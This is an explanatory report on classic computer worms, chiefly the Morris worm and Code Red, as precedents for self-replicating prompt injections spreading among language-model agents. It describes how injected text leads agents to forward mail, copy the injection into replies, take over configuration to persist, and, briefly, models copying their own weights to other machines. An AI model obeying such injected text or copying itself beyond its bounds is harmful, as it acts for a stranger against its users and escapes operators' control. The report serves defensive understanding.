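# Classic computer worms as precedents for contagion among language-model agents

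## What is a computer worm, and what would count as one among language-model agents?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network and needs no other program to carry it. The best-known outbreaks are the Morris worm of 1988, Code Red in 2001 and SQL Slammer in 2003. Interest in them has revived because some software built on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now reads mail, edits files and sends messages with little supervision. Researchers have shown that a piece of text can make one such system pass the text on to others. They named an early example Morris II, after the 1988 worm. How useful the old outbreaks are as a guide to this new kind of contagion depends on how much the two have in common.

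### Worms and viruses

The usual definitions of "worm" and "virus" come from the computer scientist Eugene Spafford. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) wrote that a worm runs independently and "can propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines". A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and does nothing until someone runs one of them.

Fred Cohen, then at the University of Southern California, wrote a virus for a security seminar and dated it to 3 November 1983, though Spafford mentions accounts of earlier viruses. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". A worm, by contrast, runs and spreads by itself, as the Morris worm did after someone released it on an internet of some 60,000 computers on the evening of 2 November 1988. It broke into a machine, started running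 there, and went on to attack the next one without any user having to open or start anything.

Some people preferred to call the destructive 1988 program a virus, because researchers at Xerox PARC had already built worms that did useful work across a network. Spafford disagreed, arguing that such a program should be named for how it spreads, because intent and effect are hard to judge. A harmless worm is still a worm by that standard, which matters here because some of the texts that spread among language models carry nothing dangerous.

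### The parts of a worm

Every worm needs a way to find other machines, a way into them, and a way to copy itself once it is in. Most also carry a payload, which is the code for anything else the worm does on an infected machine.

The Morris worm broke into machines in several ways. It exploited a flaw in fingerd, a service that answered queries about a machine's users. The service did not check the length of its input, so an overlong line overwrote the memory that determined what the program did next. The worm also exploited a debugging option in the mail program sendmail, which let it put commands where the recipient's address belonged. It guessed passwords, and it used logins that machines accepted from one another without a password. It found new targets by reading the configuration files and network information on the machine it had just captured. It copied itself by sending a 99-line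 program, which the target machine compiled and ran. That program then fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine.

The 1988 Internet worm had no payload. Five days after its release, Page (1988) wrote in *A Report On The InterNet Worm* that the "worm's role in life is to reproduce - nothing more". The damage came from the copying itself, as processes piled up on machines that the worm had infected repeatedly. The worm ran only on Sun 3 workstations and on VAX computers with variants of BSD Unix, so it could not infect every machine it reached. The machines a worm can infect are its vulnerable population, which is often much smaller than the network.

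### Agents and the context window

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces a continuation, one small chunk (a token) at a time. An agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and messages so that it can act as well as answer. The software that connects them is often called the harness. When the model's output contains a request to search a mailbox, for example, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is done.

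The harness also supplies saved memory, passwords and other credentials, and the rules about which actions need approval. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) therefore treats the whole system as the unit of security analysis. A modestly gullible model in a harness with too many privileges can do substantial harm, possibly more than a malicious model with no authority.

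At each step, the model works only from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, the agent's saved notes and whatever the tools have returned. When the window runs short of space, agent systems summarise the earlier text and continue from the summary, a process the software developer Simon Willison calls compaction. If the summary includes an instruction from the earlier text, that instruction remains in the agent's context.

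A conventional mail program keeps its instructions in its code and handles incoming mail as data. Barring a bug, nothing in a message can change what the program does. A language model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's email as tokens in a single sequence. Harnesses mark where each part came from, and developers train models to respect the marks, but the marks are also tokens, and respect for them is a learned tendency that can fail. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes two attempts at separation. Structured queries try to put prompt and data in separate channels, and another method trains a model to rank privileged instructions above untrusted content. According to the paper, both reduce the confusion, but neither directly addresses instructions that an agent stores in a file and reads again later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may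 never be fully solved*, OpenAI accepts that models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

### From prompt injection to a text that copies itself

A prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as a form of social engineering, like phishing, and specifies that the text comes from a third party, not the user or the AI. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the page's author has hidden in it a request to forward the user's mail, and the agent forwards the mail.

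A self-replicating prompt is injected text that instructs an agent to copy it into output that other agents will read. Each agent that complies exposes more agents, and each transmission from an infected agent to the next is a hop. In 2026, OpenAI found examples using an automated system that searches for attacks on its own models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one in which an agent answering an email appended the whole original message, including the injection, to its reply. The published examples show only half of a hop, because one agent copies the text but no second agent reads it and does the same. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

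The parts of a worm all have counterparts here, though some fit better than others.

| Part | Morris worm | Self-replicating prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Software flaws, guessed passwords, trusted logins | The agent follows text that it should only have read |
| Finding targets | Configuration files and network information on the victim | The agent's contacts, shared files and channels, and any agent that later reads them |
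| Copying | A small program fetches the rest from the attacking machine | The model writes the text out again, or a tool copies it at the model's request |
| Payload | None | Any action that the agent's tools and permissions allow |
| Vulnerable population | Sun 3 and VAX machines with BSD Unix | Agents that read the text, follow it, and can write where other agents read |

An attack on a real agent platform fits this scheme fairly well. *AgentWorm* (2026) targets OpenClaw, open-source agent software with more than 40,000 active instances, in a controlled testbed. The attack first takes over the agent's core configuration to survive restarts, then runs its payload at each reboot and sends itself to every new peer the agent meets. The Morris worm was less persistent, since it lived in running processes and temporary files, which a restart usually cleared.

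Classic worms and worms among language-model agents get in by more similar means than it may seem. The headline summary of Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes the shared problem as "data overlapping with control", and both software flaws of 1988 fit that description. A query overwrote memory that controlled what fingerd did next, and sendmail ran as commands what should have been an address. But those flaws were mistakes in the programs, and a length check fixes fingerd while leaving it able to do its job. A language model is built to follow instructions in text, so the fault lies only in whose instructions it followed.

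Self-replicating prompts resemble classic worms least in how they are copied. The Morris worm carried its own code for copying itself, whereas a self-replicating prompt depends on a model to copy it. The prompt cannot run independently, so by Spafford's definitions it is arguably closer to a virus. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) reports a case from August 2026 in which Håkon Måløy showed that Microsoft's Copilot assistant would carry hidden text from one Word document into the next. The documents act as hosts, and the text spreads only when somebody uses an infected document as a source. Among agents that read and write to each other unattended, a prompt can spread without anyone doing this, so "worm" is a fair name by Spafford's other criterion, which is how something spreads.

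### Three things called an "AI worm"

Journalists use the phrase for at least three different things. One is the contagious text just described. The 2024 story "Here Come the AI Worms", which Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here* (2024) quotes, was about prompts that spread between email assistants. Journalists also use other names for the same phenomenon. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* covers experiments in which agents pass one another self-propagating ideas, some of them benign.

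By June 2026 the phrase also meant an ordinary network worm directed by a language model. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes one that researchers in Toronto built and tested on an isolated network. Like earlier worms, it breaks into machines through software vulnerabilities and weak configurations, but the model works out an attack for each target. The target machines do not need to be running any AI. The researchers' own paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), mentions self-replicating prompts as earlier work that does not answer its question.

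In the remaining usage, a worm is a model that copies its own weights, the learned numbers that make it up, onto another machine and runs there. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned in October 2026 that small models might be months away from doing this across household gadgets. NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices* reports that such a worm would probably take days to copy itself. It also reports that Anthropic called its estimates of speed and reach rough, and that an outside academic cautioned that nobody had independently verified the work.

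Much of the confusion comes from the shared word "worm" and a shared ancestry. Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?* treats the Toronto program and Anthropic's experiment with smart televisions as one threat, with the Morris worm and WannaCry, a 2017 extortion worm, as forerunners. There is also some real overlap. The Toronto worm partly belongs with the self-copying models, because it installs a copy of its model on captured machines that have a suitable graphics processor. Contagious text is easier to distinguish because it spreads without moving model weights and without anyone having to break into the computer, and the software it passes through keeps working as designed.

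Confusing these mechanisms leads to bad inferences. The days a self-copying model would need to move its weights don't indicate how fast a paragraph can travel by email. The Toronto worm's success against unpatched servers doesn't show that agents will obey a stranger's message. Matsuoka makes the general point that, in attacks on agents, evidence for one mechanism is not evidence for the combination. From here on, this report discusses contagious text.

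### What a precedent has to share with the new case

In a widely circulated paper on the 1988 outbreak, Eichin and Rochlis insisted that the Morris worm was really a virus. To make the biological analogy fit, they had to distinguish lytic from lysogenic viruses and treat the whole internet as the infected host. Spafford thought this showed the danger of borrowing terms from another discipline, since maintaining the analogy can take more effort than it is worth. His warning applies equally to people who study language models and borrow terms from 1988.

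The history of classic worms is a reason to expect similar outcomes among language-model agents only if whatever caused the earlier outcomes is also present among agents. A shared name or a general resemblance, such as spreading over networks, is not enough. Applying a lesson from the old worms requires identifying what caused the original result, finding that cause among agents, and checking that nothing about agents cancels its effect. Because different lessons depend on different causes, some may apply to agents even if others do not.

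The Morris worm infected only two families of computers, because only those machines were vulnerable to the way it attacked. A population so uniform that one flaw exposes most of its members is called a monoculture. Many language-model agents run on the same few models, so they may form a monoculture, but only if they respond similarly to the same text despite their different instructions and tools.

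The patching lesson, by contrast, depends on each conventional worm exploiting a fixed set of vulnerabilities, as Guan and colleagues note. Repairing that set has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread. The lesson applies to agents if engineers can also find and remove their weakness without taking away what makes an agent useful.

Classic worms spread quickly because they chose their own targets and attacked without anyone having to act. A self-replicating prompt can't spread until an agent reads it, which may take a second or a week. Its speed therefore depends at least as much on how quickly agents read and answer one another as on how quickly the network delivers messages.

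When a worm spread in 1988, a group at Berkeley had interim countermeasures ready in under twelve hours, but some sites received them late because they had disconnected themselves for safety. Defenders had noticed the worm quickly because it overloaded machines and slowed them almost to a stop. A text that spreads among language-model agents by adding one paragraph to each outgoing message might have no such visible effect. But a company that supplies a model to many agents can centrally refuse or slow their requests, which nobody could do for the Unix machines of 1988.

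## How did the Morris worm get out of hand in 1988?

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote his worm so that a copy reaching an infected machine would usually detect the existing copy, and one of the two would stop. This check mostly failed, so copies accumulated on the same machines until many could do no other work. Morris had taken care to hide the worm, but the buildup made it obvious within hours.

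### The first night

Cornell's mail logs record tests of the sendmail attack from 19 October 1988. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, put the first run of the finished worm at 5:01:59 pm Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November, and the infection of a second Cornell machine by 5:04. Others thought the worm started at MIT, through a remote login from Cornell, and the court that heard Morris's appeal accepted that he released it from MIT to disguise its source. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, put the start at around 6 pm, about when the worm infected a public-access machine at MIT.

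The later times come mostly from Spafford's chronology, and some are approximate because clocks drifted and machines crashed. At 6:30 pm a machine at the University of Pittsburgh infected one at the RAND Corporation. Administrators at Stanford found the worm at 9 pm. At 10:04 it entered Berkeley's gateway, a machine that connects a local network to others, and two people there soon noticed an unusual load. By midnight it had also reached Princeton, Maryland, Dartmouth and an Army research laboratory.

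The worm entered the University of Utah's gateway at 11:49 pm. Within an hour, about 100 processes were waiting to run on that machine, where fewer than 10 would have been normal at that time of night. The worm infected Princeton's main computer at 12:21 am, and the computer crashed under the load.

Warnings spread more slowly than the worm. Peter Yee posted "We are under attack" to a mailing list at 2:38 am, and Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a fix for sendmail at 5:54. At 7:30, Spafford found Purdue's infected machines too overloaded for him to read his mail, which included Bostic's warning. He mistook the problem for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

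### Several ways in

The worm could enter a machine through a debugging feature in sendmail. Eichin and Rochlis write that several people had told Berkeley that one release of its Unix had the feature switched on by default, and that the next release still did. Administrators often left it on because sendmail was hard to configure and the feature helped them test it. The worm's attack on the finger service worked only on VAX computers. On Suns it crashed the service, although Spafford reports that a working Sun version would have taken only hours to write.

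As a convenience, Berkeley Unix let users list the machines and logins from which they could connect without a password. This trust was often mutual, so a list of the machines a computer trusted was also a fair guide to which machines trusted it.

The worm also spread by guessing passwords. Each machine kept its users' passwords in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read, so the worm could scramble its own guesses and compare the results without any failed logins. It tried users' names, a built-in list of 432 words and then the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that this quickly broke more than half of their passwords. Because people reused passwords, breaking one account often let the worm into the same person's accounts on other machines.

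Because the worm had so many routes into a machine, closing one did little to stop it. On Thursday afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines with a repaired sendmail. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than twelve hours that the repair was not enough, but nobody had publicised this.

### Known contacts instead of random addresses

The worm searched a captured machine's records for the names of trusted machines, machines to which users forwarded their mail, and gateways in the routing table, which tells a computer where to send traffic. It attacked gateways first. Accounts differ on whether it also guessed addresses. Spafford describes it trying possible machine numbers on directly connected networks. Eichin and Rochlis found code for guessing but concluded that it probably never worked, and they saw no such attack when they ran the worm under observation.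 Neither account describes it guessing addresses across the whole internet.

Morris has not publicly explained this choice, but guessing addresses at random would have been slow. The internet's addressing scheme allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, and about 60,000 computers were connected, so a random guess would have found a computer roughly once in 70,000 tries, and a vulnerable one even less often. A machine named in a victim's files almost certainly existed, and it might accept the victim's logins without a password.

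In this respect, the Morris worm is a closer precedent for contagion among language-model agents than worms that pick addresses at random. An agent that passes on a self-replicating prompt also sends it to contacts and shared files it already has, so its existing relationships determine where the infection can go next.

### The one-in-seven rule

A newly arrived worm normally tried to connect to a fixed network port on its own machine, where an earlier copy would be listening. If a copy answered, the two randomly chose which of them would quit. According to Spafford, however, one worm in seven skipped this check, and he calls these worms "immortal". The exception may have been meant to stop administrators from protecting a machine with a small program that answered as a worm would. The appeals court gave the same explanation.

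Suppose worms reach a machine one at a time, and the check always works when a worm runs it. After *n* arrivals, the machine holds an average of *n*/7 immortal copies and at most one ordinary copy. The chance that it holds at least one immortal copy is 1 − (6/7)ⁿ.

| Arrivals (*n*) | Chance of at least one immortal copy | Average number of immortal copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 54% | 0.7 |
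| 10 | 79% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 99% | 4.3 |
| 225 | almost 100% | 32 |

The number in the last row comes from the outbreak. Between midnight and 7:30 am, a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts through the finger service from machines at Cornell. Many of those attempts may have failed, so the machine may have held far fewer than 32 immortal copies. Still, when worms arrive 30 times an hour, even an exception that applies to few of them can leave many immortal copies running.

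The check also worked badly for the other six worms in seven. A worm that lost the draw quit only after it had gathered its lists of machines and users, tried the obvious passwords, and tried ten words from its dictionary against every account. At 30 arrivals an hour, about 26 would be ordinary worms. If each loser took half an hour to finish (an assumed figure), up to 13 of them would be running at any moment. On a slower machine they would take longer, so more would overlap.

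Eichin and Rochlis also found timing errors. When several worms started within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other, only one became the listener. The rest gave up trying to listen, so later checks could not reach them. On a heavily loaded machine, the exchange between two worms could also time out, and both would then keep running. Overload therefore made the check less effective, which let more worms keep running and increased the load further.

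Machines running many copies of the worm probably also spread it faster. Each copy shuffled its list of targets differently, so copies on the same machine were likely to attack different computers. Eichin and Rochlis thought that a machine might infect others at a rate proportional to the number of copies it was running.

The worm's disguise could not hide dozens of processes on a machine that had almost stopped responding. The worm deleted its files from the disk, ran under the name of an ordinary Unix command interpreter, and replaced itself with a new process about every three minutes. Replacing the process kept any one of them from building up a suspicious amount of computing time and restored the worm's priority, which Unix lowers for programs that have been running for a long time.

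The build-up of copies that did the damage also exposed the worm, and Eichin and Rochlis call the flawed check for existing copies critical to the worm's ultimate failure. With a working check, the worm would have done less harm to each machine but might have spread for much longer before anyone looked for it.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers. The 60,000 figure is reasonably solid, since it comes from a presentation that Mark Lottor gave to internet engineers in October 1988. The 6,000 figure comes from applying a guess about a single university to the whole internet.

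On Thursday evening a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller. They said the internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's 2,000 hosts. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with them during the crisis, call the infection rate "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that 10% of 60,000 would be 6,000, but others announced that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines without explaining the calculation.

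Even an exact count at MIT would not have justified that step, because sites differed in their share of vulnerable Sun 3 and VAX machines and in the precautions they had taken. For example, MIT's Project Athena, a campus computing system, had already disabled the debugging feature in sendmail.

Other estimates are not much firmer. Spafford first wrote that the worm affected less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000 and attributed it only to "some estimates". Clifford Stoll, who helped fight the worm, surveyed the network and found about 2,000 infections within fifteen hours. But Eichin and Rochlis quote a message from Stanford reporting that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was accurate, Stanford alone accounted for more than half of Stoll's total.

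"A few thousand" infected machines is about as precise an estimate as this evidence allows. The evidence also doesn't give a compromise rate, the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time. The chronologies record when people at each site noticed the worm, which is of little help in estimating how many machines it had infected by then.

### Taking the worm apart

Teams at Berkeley and MIT translated the worm's machine code back into readable C. MIT finished at 5 am on Friday and Berkeley at 9 am. Both teams decided not to publish the C code, because someone could have added a destructive line or two and released the worm again before administrators repaired their machines. They were willing to explain how the worm worked, since writing a new one from a description would take much more skill.

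Meanwhile, repairs spread through people who already knew one another. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, credits an "old boy network" of Unix experts who used email and the telephone. At 8:18 on Thursday morning, Spafford forwarded Bostic's repair to a newsgroup, a mailing list and more than 30 administrators, most of whom had not yet heard about the worm. His correspondents became a mailing list with over 300 members.

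Responders relied on acquaintances to share information, which left gaps. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the finger attack soon after 8 am on Thursday, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than twelve hours. People at Purdue and MIT had to rediscover it that evening, and a mail fault kept Purdue's explanation from leaving the campus. When the MIT team telephoned Berkeley early on Friday to exchange code, they had some difficulty persuading the person who answered that they were not the attackers.

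Sites that had disconnected were harder to help. Eichin and Rochlis rate complete isolation as very effective at stopping the worm, but it also kept a site's staff from reporting what they had found. Shutting down only the mail service was worse, because the worm still had other ways in and machines further along the mail route no longer received warnings.

Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 am on Thursday. It listed three steps that would stop the worm, including a fix for the finger service, which nobody else had yet identified as a way in. The warning reached Project Athena just before 6 am on Saturday, probably because one of the mail relays on its route was offline for most of the crisis.

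By then the outbreak was nearly over. Reynolds writes that administrators had cleared most computers within 48 to 72 hours, and that universities were quicker than government and commercial sites. Traffic was almost back to normal by 8 November, although some sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks. Monitors recorded the last infection attempt in early December.

### CERT, the trial and Spafford's complaint

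About 50 people met on 8 November with officials of the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, to review the outbreak. They concluded that informal contacts were almost the only reason the worm had been stopped so quickly, and recommended a formal crisis centre. One was set up only after a second incident, on 29 November, when an intruder broke into a computer on Milnet, the military part of the internet. Officials cut Milnet's links to the research network Arpanet, and two days of confusion followed, partly because the Defense Communications Agency described the disconnection as a test.

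DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to emergencies on Arpanet and Milnet. Spafford worried that other networks would have to create their own teams, and that rivalry between them might slow information sharing.

*The New York Times* identified Morris as the worm's author on 5 November. In January 1990 he became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

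Morris argued on appeal that the government had not proved that he intended to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court held that the government had to prove he intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the resulting loss. The ruling mattered because much of the harm came from a faulty check. Spafford still thought the release itself was unlikely to have been an accident, since the worm needed a complicated command to start and had no mechanism for halting its spread.

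Fifteen years after the outbreak, Spafford complained that the computing community had not learned from it. He found that systems still had the same weaknesses: misplaced trust between machines, programs that did not check the length of their input, and unsafe default settings. Buffer overflows, which had let the worm in through the finger service, made up more than a quarter of the flaws then being reported. Attackers regularly broke into sites through flaws for which patches had been available for months.

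By 2003, Spafford noted, every modern version of Unix could keep scrambled passwords in a file that only administrators could read. But he thought the response to outbreaks had improved little. CERT often published warnings weeks or months after they appeared on mailing lists, and the many people who worked together in 1988 had done better than he expected any single centre to do. Those people had lost access to email and telephone lists when their computers went down. With telephone calls beginning to move onto the internet, Spafford warned that a future worm could disable the communications needed to fight it.

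## How did Code Red infect 359,000 servers in a day, and what equation describes it?

Code Red found its victims by trying randomly chosen internet addresses, a method called random scanning. On 19 July 2001 it infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours. It sent so much traffic to monitored networks that researchers could estimate its compromise rate, which nobody could do for the Morris worm. A short equation describes most of its growth.

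### The flaw and the outbreak

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software. An indexing feature in IIS did not check the length of its input, the same kind of mistake that had let the Morris worm in through the finger service. The security company eEye announced the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, dates the first infections to 12 July.

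On each infected machine, the worm started 99 threads, parts of a program that run side by side. Each thread picked an address, tried the attack on whatever was there, and went on to the next. A hundredth thread defaced the web pages of some servers. The worm also checked the machine's clock, spreading from the 1st to the 19th of the month and switching on the 20th to flooding the White House website with traffic. The July outbreak therefore stopped at midnight UTC, when almost every infected machine switched at once.

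The worm existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it but left the flaw in place. On 19 July, so many machines were attacking that some were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users had no idea that they were running a web server. They found that in August the number of active infected machines rose at about 8 am local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, whereas people don't usually switch off a production web server when they go home.

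### Two versions of the same worm

A program calculates "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The first version of Code Red gave each thread a fixed seed, so every infected machine worked through the same hundred lists of addresses from the beginning.

In *Code-Red* (2001), an email sent to a security mailing list in the early hours of 20 July, Stuart Staniford explained why this worm spread so slowly. He called his work "late night, hasty math". If all copies run at the same speed, a new copy never overtakes the first. Only the first copy reaches new addresses, and the others follow behind it, attacking machines that are already infected or cannot be infected. The total then grows by a fixed number of machines per hour, however many copies are running. At 1.8 machines per hour, the rate Staniford estimated for the second version,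 the worm would gain about 43 machines a day, or 300 a week.

Moore and colleagues also used the fixed lists to identify the first version. They saw infected machines probe the same 23 addresses in a network they monitored, then rebuilt the worm's number generator and obtained the same 23 addresses from it. The first three machines to probe their network did not appear on the part of the lists that the researchers had generated, so they concluded that someone had infected those three deliberately to start the outbreak.

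The second version, which used a random seed, appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Each copy now searched its own list, so every new victim added to the search, and growth became exponential. Staniford inferred from the traffic alone that a new version existed, because the fixed-seed worm could not have caused such a steep rise. Analysts later confirmed this by disassembling the new worm.

The two versions come close to a controlled experiment because both exploited the same flaw, using 99 threads, in the same population of machines. One spread slowly for a week, while the other infected most of that population in a day. Moore and colleagues write that the seed was the only difference, but Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, write that the new version also stopped defacing websites and had a payload aimed at the White House. Neither change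 would affect how a worm finds victims.

Overlapping searches could slow a self-replicating prompt in a similar way. If every infected agent writes to the same few contacts, the tenth reaches almost none that the first nine missed.

### Deriving the equation

Staniford and colleagues call their account of Code Red's second version the random constant spread model. In it, *N* is the vulnerable population, *a* is the fraction of that population infected by time *t*, and *K* is the initial compromise rate, in new victims per infected machine per hour.

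At time *t* there are *Na* infected machines. In a short interval *dt*, each of them finds *K dt* vulnerable machines, but only a fraction 1 − *a* of those are still uninfected. The number of new infections is therefore

*N da* = (*Na*) × *K*(1 − *a*) *dt*

and dividing both sides by *N dt* gives

*da/dt* = *Ka*(1 − *a*).

To solve this, put everything containing *a* on one side, which gives *da* / [*a*(1 − *a*)] = *K dt*. The left side equals *da/a* + *da*/(1 − *a*), and integrating it produces the logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*), the ratio of infected to uninfected machines. So

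ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] = *K*(*t* − *T*)

or, solved for *a*,

*a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*))).

The constant *T* is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Long before *T*, growth is exponential because nearly every vulnerable machine that a copy finds is uninfected. Long after *T*, copies find few machines left to infect, so *a* levels off close to 1, which is called saturation. Epidemiologists had known this pattern, logistic growth, for many years.

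The derivation needs several assumptions:

- *N* is fixed. Nobody repairs a machine, switches one on or off, or adds a new one during the outbreak.
- *K* is the same for every infected machine, whatever its processor or connection.
- Every copy chooses addresses completely at random, so any infected machine is equally likely to reach any other.
- A machine that the worm infects stays infected, and a second infection does not make it attack any faster.

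None of these was quite true of Code Red. Moore and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the curve and their data to machines that people repaired or disconnected during the day. Zou, Gong and Towsley, in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, add that the worm's traffic congested some routers, which slowed its spread. Rohloff and Basar stress that random scanning involves luck, whereas the equation gives a single curve. Luck matters most in the first hours, when only a few copies are searching. Later models add recovery or limit which machines can reach each other, but the simple equation fits a single day well without either.

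### What K depends on

An internet address of the kind Code Red used is a 32-bit number, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of them. If *N* of them belong to vulnerable machines, a random guess finds one with probability *N*/2³². A copy that makes *s* guesses per hour therefore finds

*K* = *sN*/2³²

vulnerable machines per hour. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one guess in 12,000 succeeds. For *K* to be 1.8 per hour, each infected machine must try about 21,500 addresses an hour, or 6 per second.

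Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm making 10 scans per second among 300,000 vulnerable machines. For that worm, the formula gives a *K* of 2.5 per hour, close to the 2.6 of the curve that fitted the simulation.

The match with the real worm is worse. Moore and colleagues report about 11 probes per second from each infected computer, which would make *K* about 3.3. They don't discuss the discrepancy. One possible reason is that a computer usually resends its opening packet when it gets no answer, so a monitor watching unused addresses may count one attempt several times.

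*K* is proportional to *N*, the number of vulnerable machines, so a worm that attacks widely used software has more potential victims and also finds them more often. Staniford and colleagues remark that the speed of infection depends only on *K* and "not at all on the number of machines", which is true for a given *K*. If Code Red had scanned at the same speed when only a tenth as many machines were vulnerable, *K* would have been 0.18, and the worm would have needed about 58 hours instead of seven to infect half of them. *K* was only about 0.7 when Code Red returned on 1 August because administrators had repaired many of the servers.

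The number 2³² has no obvious counterpart for agents, because a self-replicating prompt spreads through existing contacts. Its compromise rate depends on how many messages an infected agent sends and how many of the readers comply.

### The numbers for 19 July

With *K* at 1.8 and *N* at 359,000, the solution gives the length of each stage. A worm that starts on one machine begins with a ratio of infected to uninfected machines of about 1 to 359,000, and the ratio reaches 1 when half the machines are infected. The natural logarithm of 359,000 is 12.8, and dividing it by 1.8 gives 7.1 hours to reach that point. The worm takes about 4.6 of those hours to infect the first 1%.

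The middle of the outbreak is much quicker. As the infected share rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio of infected to uninfected servers rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.4, which divided by the growth rate gives 2.4 hours. A network operator who first noticed the worm at 10% would have had about two and a half hours before it reached 90%.

Growth is fastest when half of the vulnerable servers are infected. At that point the equation gives *KN*/4 new infections per hour, or about 2,700 per minute. Moore and colleagues measured a peak of about 2,000 per minute, but their best data stopped around then, so they could not tell how long the peak lasted.

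They fitted the same equation to their own counts and obtained a *K* of 1.6, with the halfway point at 16:00 UTC. On that curve, the worm had already infected about 24 machines by 10:00, when they first noticed it. Whoever released it may have started it on several machines, or some time earlier.

### Counting infected machines from a distance

Researchers could not inspect the infected machines directly, so they worked from the traffic they received. Staniford used data from Ken Eichmann of the Chemical Abstracts Service, a scientific publisher in Ohio, who had counted the web probes reaching his site each hour and the distinct addresses they came from. Staniford fitted the curve to the probe counts by hand, choosing *K* = 1.8. The model column below shows the published fit at each labelled hour, with *T* = 11.9 and a ceiling of 510,000 probes per hour. It leaves out the roughly 13,000 probes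 an hour that the site was receiving before the new version of the worm appeared.

| Hour on 19 July | Probes counted | Model | Distinct source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09 | 16,819 | 3,000 | 3,325 |
| 10 | 36,589 | 16,000 | 7,838 |
| 11 | 116,083 | 84,000 | 26,823 |
| 12 | 295,348 | 278,000 | 68,085 |
| 13 | 466,542 | 448,000 | 103,522 |
| 14 | 520,973 | 499,000 | 113,451 |
| 15 | 513,513 | 508,000 | 115,124 |

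With the background subtracted, the model is close to the data from 12:00 on but too low at 10:00 and 11:00. Staniford and colleagues claim only "a reasonable first approximation". The flat top of the curve shows that the worm had found most of its victims several hours before it stopped spreading at midnight.

They fitted the equation to the number of probes reaching a site because that number is proportional to the number of infected machines. Each copy of the worm has the same chance of hitting the site in any given minute. The number of distinct addresses is a poorer guide because a newly infected machine isn't counted until it happens to probe the site, which can take a long time when the site is small. Eichmann's site never recorded more than about 115,000 addresses in an hour, less than a third of the total that CAIDA found that day.

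CAIDA reduced this delay by monitoring a much larger block of addresses, a research network covering 1/256 of the internet's total. Its researchers looked for attempts to reach machines there that did not exist. Ordinary users have no reason to contact such addresses, so the traffic comes mostly from scanning programs and faults. At 6 scans per second, an infected machine would hit the block about once every 43 seconds. The researchers also used two much smaller blocks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, and an infected machine would take about three hours on average to hit either one. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, found that the count of infected machines did rise more slowly when measured from the smaller blocks.

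The records are incomplete from 16:30 UTC, close to the peak, when a campus router began blocking the worm's traffic before it reached the monitor. From then on, the researchers relied partly on samples taken by the router. A later break in those samples made half an hour of new infections appear as a spike of 7,700 in one minute.

The figure of 359,000 also counts addresses, which don't correspond exactly to machines. Internet providers often give a computer a new address when it reconnects, so one machine can be counted many times. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw about two million addresses spreading the worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Machines that share a connection can also be counted as one. Moore and colleagues consider address counts unreliable over periods longer than a day, but the July outbreak was short enough for 359,000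 to be a fair estimate. It is far better founded than the figure of 6,000 for the Morris worm.

### Did it double every 23 minutes or every 37?

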